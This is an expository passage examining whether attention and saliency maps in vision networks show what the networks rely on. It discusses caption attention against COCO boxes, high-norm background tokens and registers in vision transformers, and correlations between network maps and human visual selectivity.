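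The noise test is an imperfect measure of whether a classifier uses the background, however, because noise on the water around a ship could interfere with recognising the ship itself, even if the water provided no evidence. The maps offer some independent support for the role of the background. Among the photographs whose maps overlapped least with the object, Moayeri and colleagues found maps that were bright on the water in pictures of ships and on branches in pictures of birds. But they selected those photographs for their unusual maps, so the examples don't show how common reliance on the background is.

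The attributes illustrate the problem of evidence spread over many parts. A linear classifier given only the list of attributes identifies the class with 93.3% accuracy, so the attributes are clearly informative about the class. Yet replacing a single attribute with grey pixels usually lowered a network's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the largest average drop for any group of networks was about 3.5 points. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the attributes are not very important to the networks. Redundancy is another possible explanation, since an image of a car with its wheels greyed out still shows the windscreen, the body and the road.

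### Attention while writing a caption

In the same paper as the mosaics, Pandey and colleagues also measured learned maps on photographs, using a network that writes captions one word at a time. For each word, the network computes attention weights over a 14 by 14 grid. It learns only from photographs and captions, but the dataset, COCO, also has boxes around objects. To test whether the maps match objects that people recognise, they computed the cosine similarity between the enlarged attention map and the dog's box whenever the network produced a word such as "dog".

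They report the first three values below. The fourth follows from the value for random cells.

| Map | Average cosine similarity with the box |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.54 |
| The 20 cells with the highest weights | 0.43 |
| 20 random cells | 0.24 |
| Uniform map (calculated) | about 0.75 |

A uniform map has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{a}$ with a box that covers a share $a$ of the image. For 20 random cells out of 196, the expected similarity is $\sqrt{20/196}\,\sqrt{a} = 0.32\sqrt{a}$. The observed average for random cells was 0.24, so the average of $\sqrt{a}$ must be about 0.75. A uniform map would score that average, higher than the 0.54 for the attention weights, because the boxes are large and cosine similarity is higher when a map covers all of a box. The difference between 0.54 and 0.24 is therefore weak evidence that attention finds the object.

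The top 20 cells are fairly compared with 20 random ones. For a given box, the cosine similarity is proportional to the number of cells inside it, so the top cells fell inside the box about 1.8 times as often as random ones. If all the boxes were the same size, they would cover 56% of the image and contain nearly all the top cells. The higher rate is good evidence that attention favours the named object, or at least the part of the photograph where such objects tend to be. Scoring the weights for "dog" against the box of another object in the same photograph could help distinguish these two explanations.

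The result doesn't establish that the word depends on the pixels in the box. In the mosaics, where the decisive picture was known, networks often answered correctly while putting the highest weight on the wrong picture. Pandey and colleagues call the captioning measure crude, and they turned to mosaics because several issues make "interpretability" ill-defined in captioning.

### High attention on empty background

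Vision transformers represent each patch of an image as a list of numbers called a token, and attention weights determine how much information each token takes from the others. In some large transformers, nearly empty background patches receive high weights. Darcet and colleagues described these artefacts in 2024 and traced them to tokens with an unusually large norm (the token's length as a vector).

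*Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) summarises the findings of Darcet and colleagues. Attention in an older model, DINO, centred on the main objects, whereas its successor, DINOv2, had scattered high values, especially in the background. The large tokens tend to appear where neighbouring patches look alike, as they might in a clear sky. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses these redundant tokens to store information about the whole image. In support of this, a classifier identified the image better from one large token than from one ordinary token, but large tokens were less useful for reconstructing the image.

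An attention map may correctly identify a token that affects the output but be wrong about which pixels matter. For example, the output can depend on the token for a patch of sky because that token contains information from a dog elsewhere in the photograph. The attention weight alone can't show whether the network also uses the sky itself.

Darcet and colleagues addressed this by retraining the network with extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image and can store this information instead. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to remove the large tokens from the image patches without retraining, by editing the activations of the neurons that create them. It also cites evidence that transformers give such tokens excessive attention. If specific neurons cause the artefacts, a patch of background can be bright even when nothing in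 it is relevant.

Tests on small networks might never reveal this problem. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines five of the 2024 claims, including one that large tokens become prominent in models with more than 300 million parameters. Networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 are usually far smaller. If the claim holds, an attention map could do well on every assembled image in a small network and still mislead in a large one. Researchers could use assembled images to test large pretrained transformers, for example by surrounding a mosaic with a plain grey border, which carries no information about the label, and measuring how much attention falls on it.

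### Maps compared with human vision

In *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021) compared network maps with the parts of a photograph that people look at or find informative. This tests a broader version of the claim that a map matches recognisable objects. For each of 25 photographs, they combined six maps of human responses into one. Three came from tasks in which participants rated how recognisable small patches were, judged whether a dot had moved, or reproduced a dot's position from memory. The other three came from existing eye-tracking data.

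Maps based on guided backpropagation had an average correlation of 0.51 with the combined human map. Learned attention modules, including the one by Jetley and colleagues, averaged 0.38, and class activation maps averaged 0.27. The highest correlation for a single network and method was 0.71, from AlexNet with a noise-averaged version of guided backpropagation. Langlois and colleagues blurred each kind of map by the amount that gave the best match, and results on held-out photographs were nearly the same.

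They take this as a sign that the same regions are informative to people and machines. But guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, so the most human-like maps come from a method that can depend very little on what the network has learned. In the comparison with human maps, the choice of training set explained only 1.5% of the variation in the correlations, compared with 35.9% for the type of map and 25.3% for the architecture. Older models of visual attention that don't use deep networks predicted the human maps about as well. Guided backpropagation may simply highlight the same edges and contrasts that people favour. Scoring maps from untrained networks in the same way would show how much of the match comes from learning.

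Langlois and colleagues also multiplied a grey version of each photograph by a network map, showed the result to people for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose the words that described the photograph. People did better with the map for that photograph than with one made for another. In the reverse experiment, the researchers masked photographs with human maps, and the networks' answers stayed closer to their original ones when the map belonged to the photograph.

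The second experiment measures how the networks' outputs change, so it is evidence about what they use. It suggests that they rely on information in the regions people favour. However, a mask made for another photograph is an easy baseline to beat, since it will often hide the object. An edge map of the same photograph would be a harder baseline.
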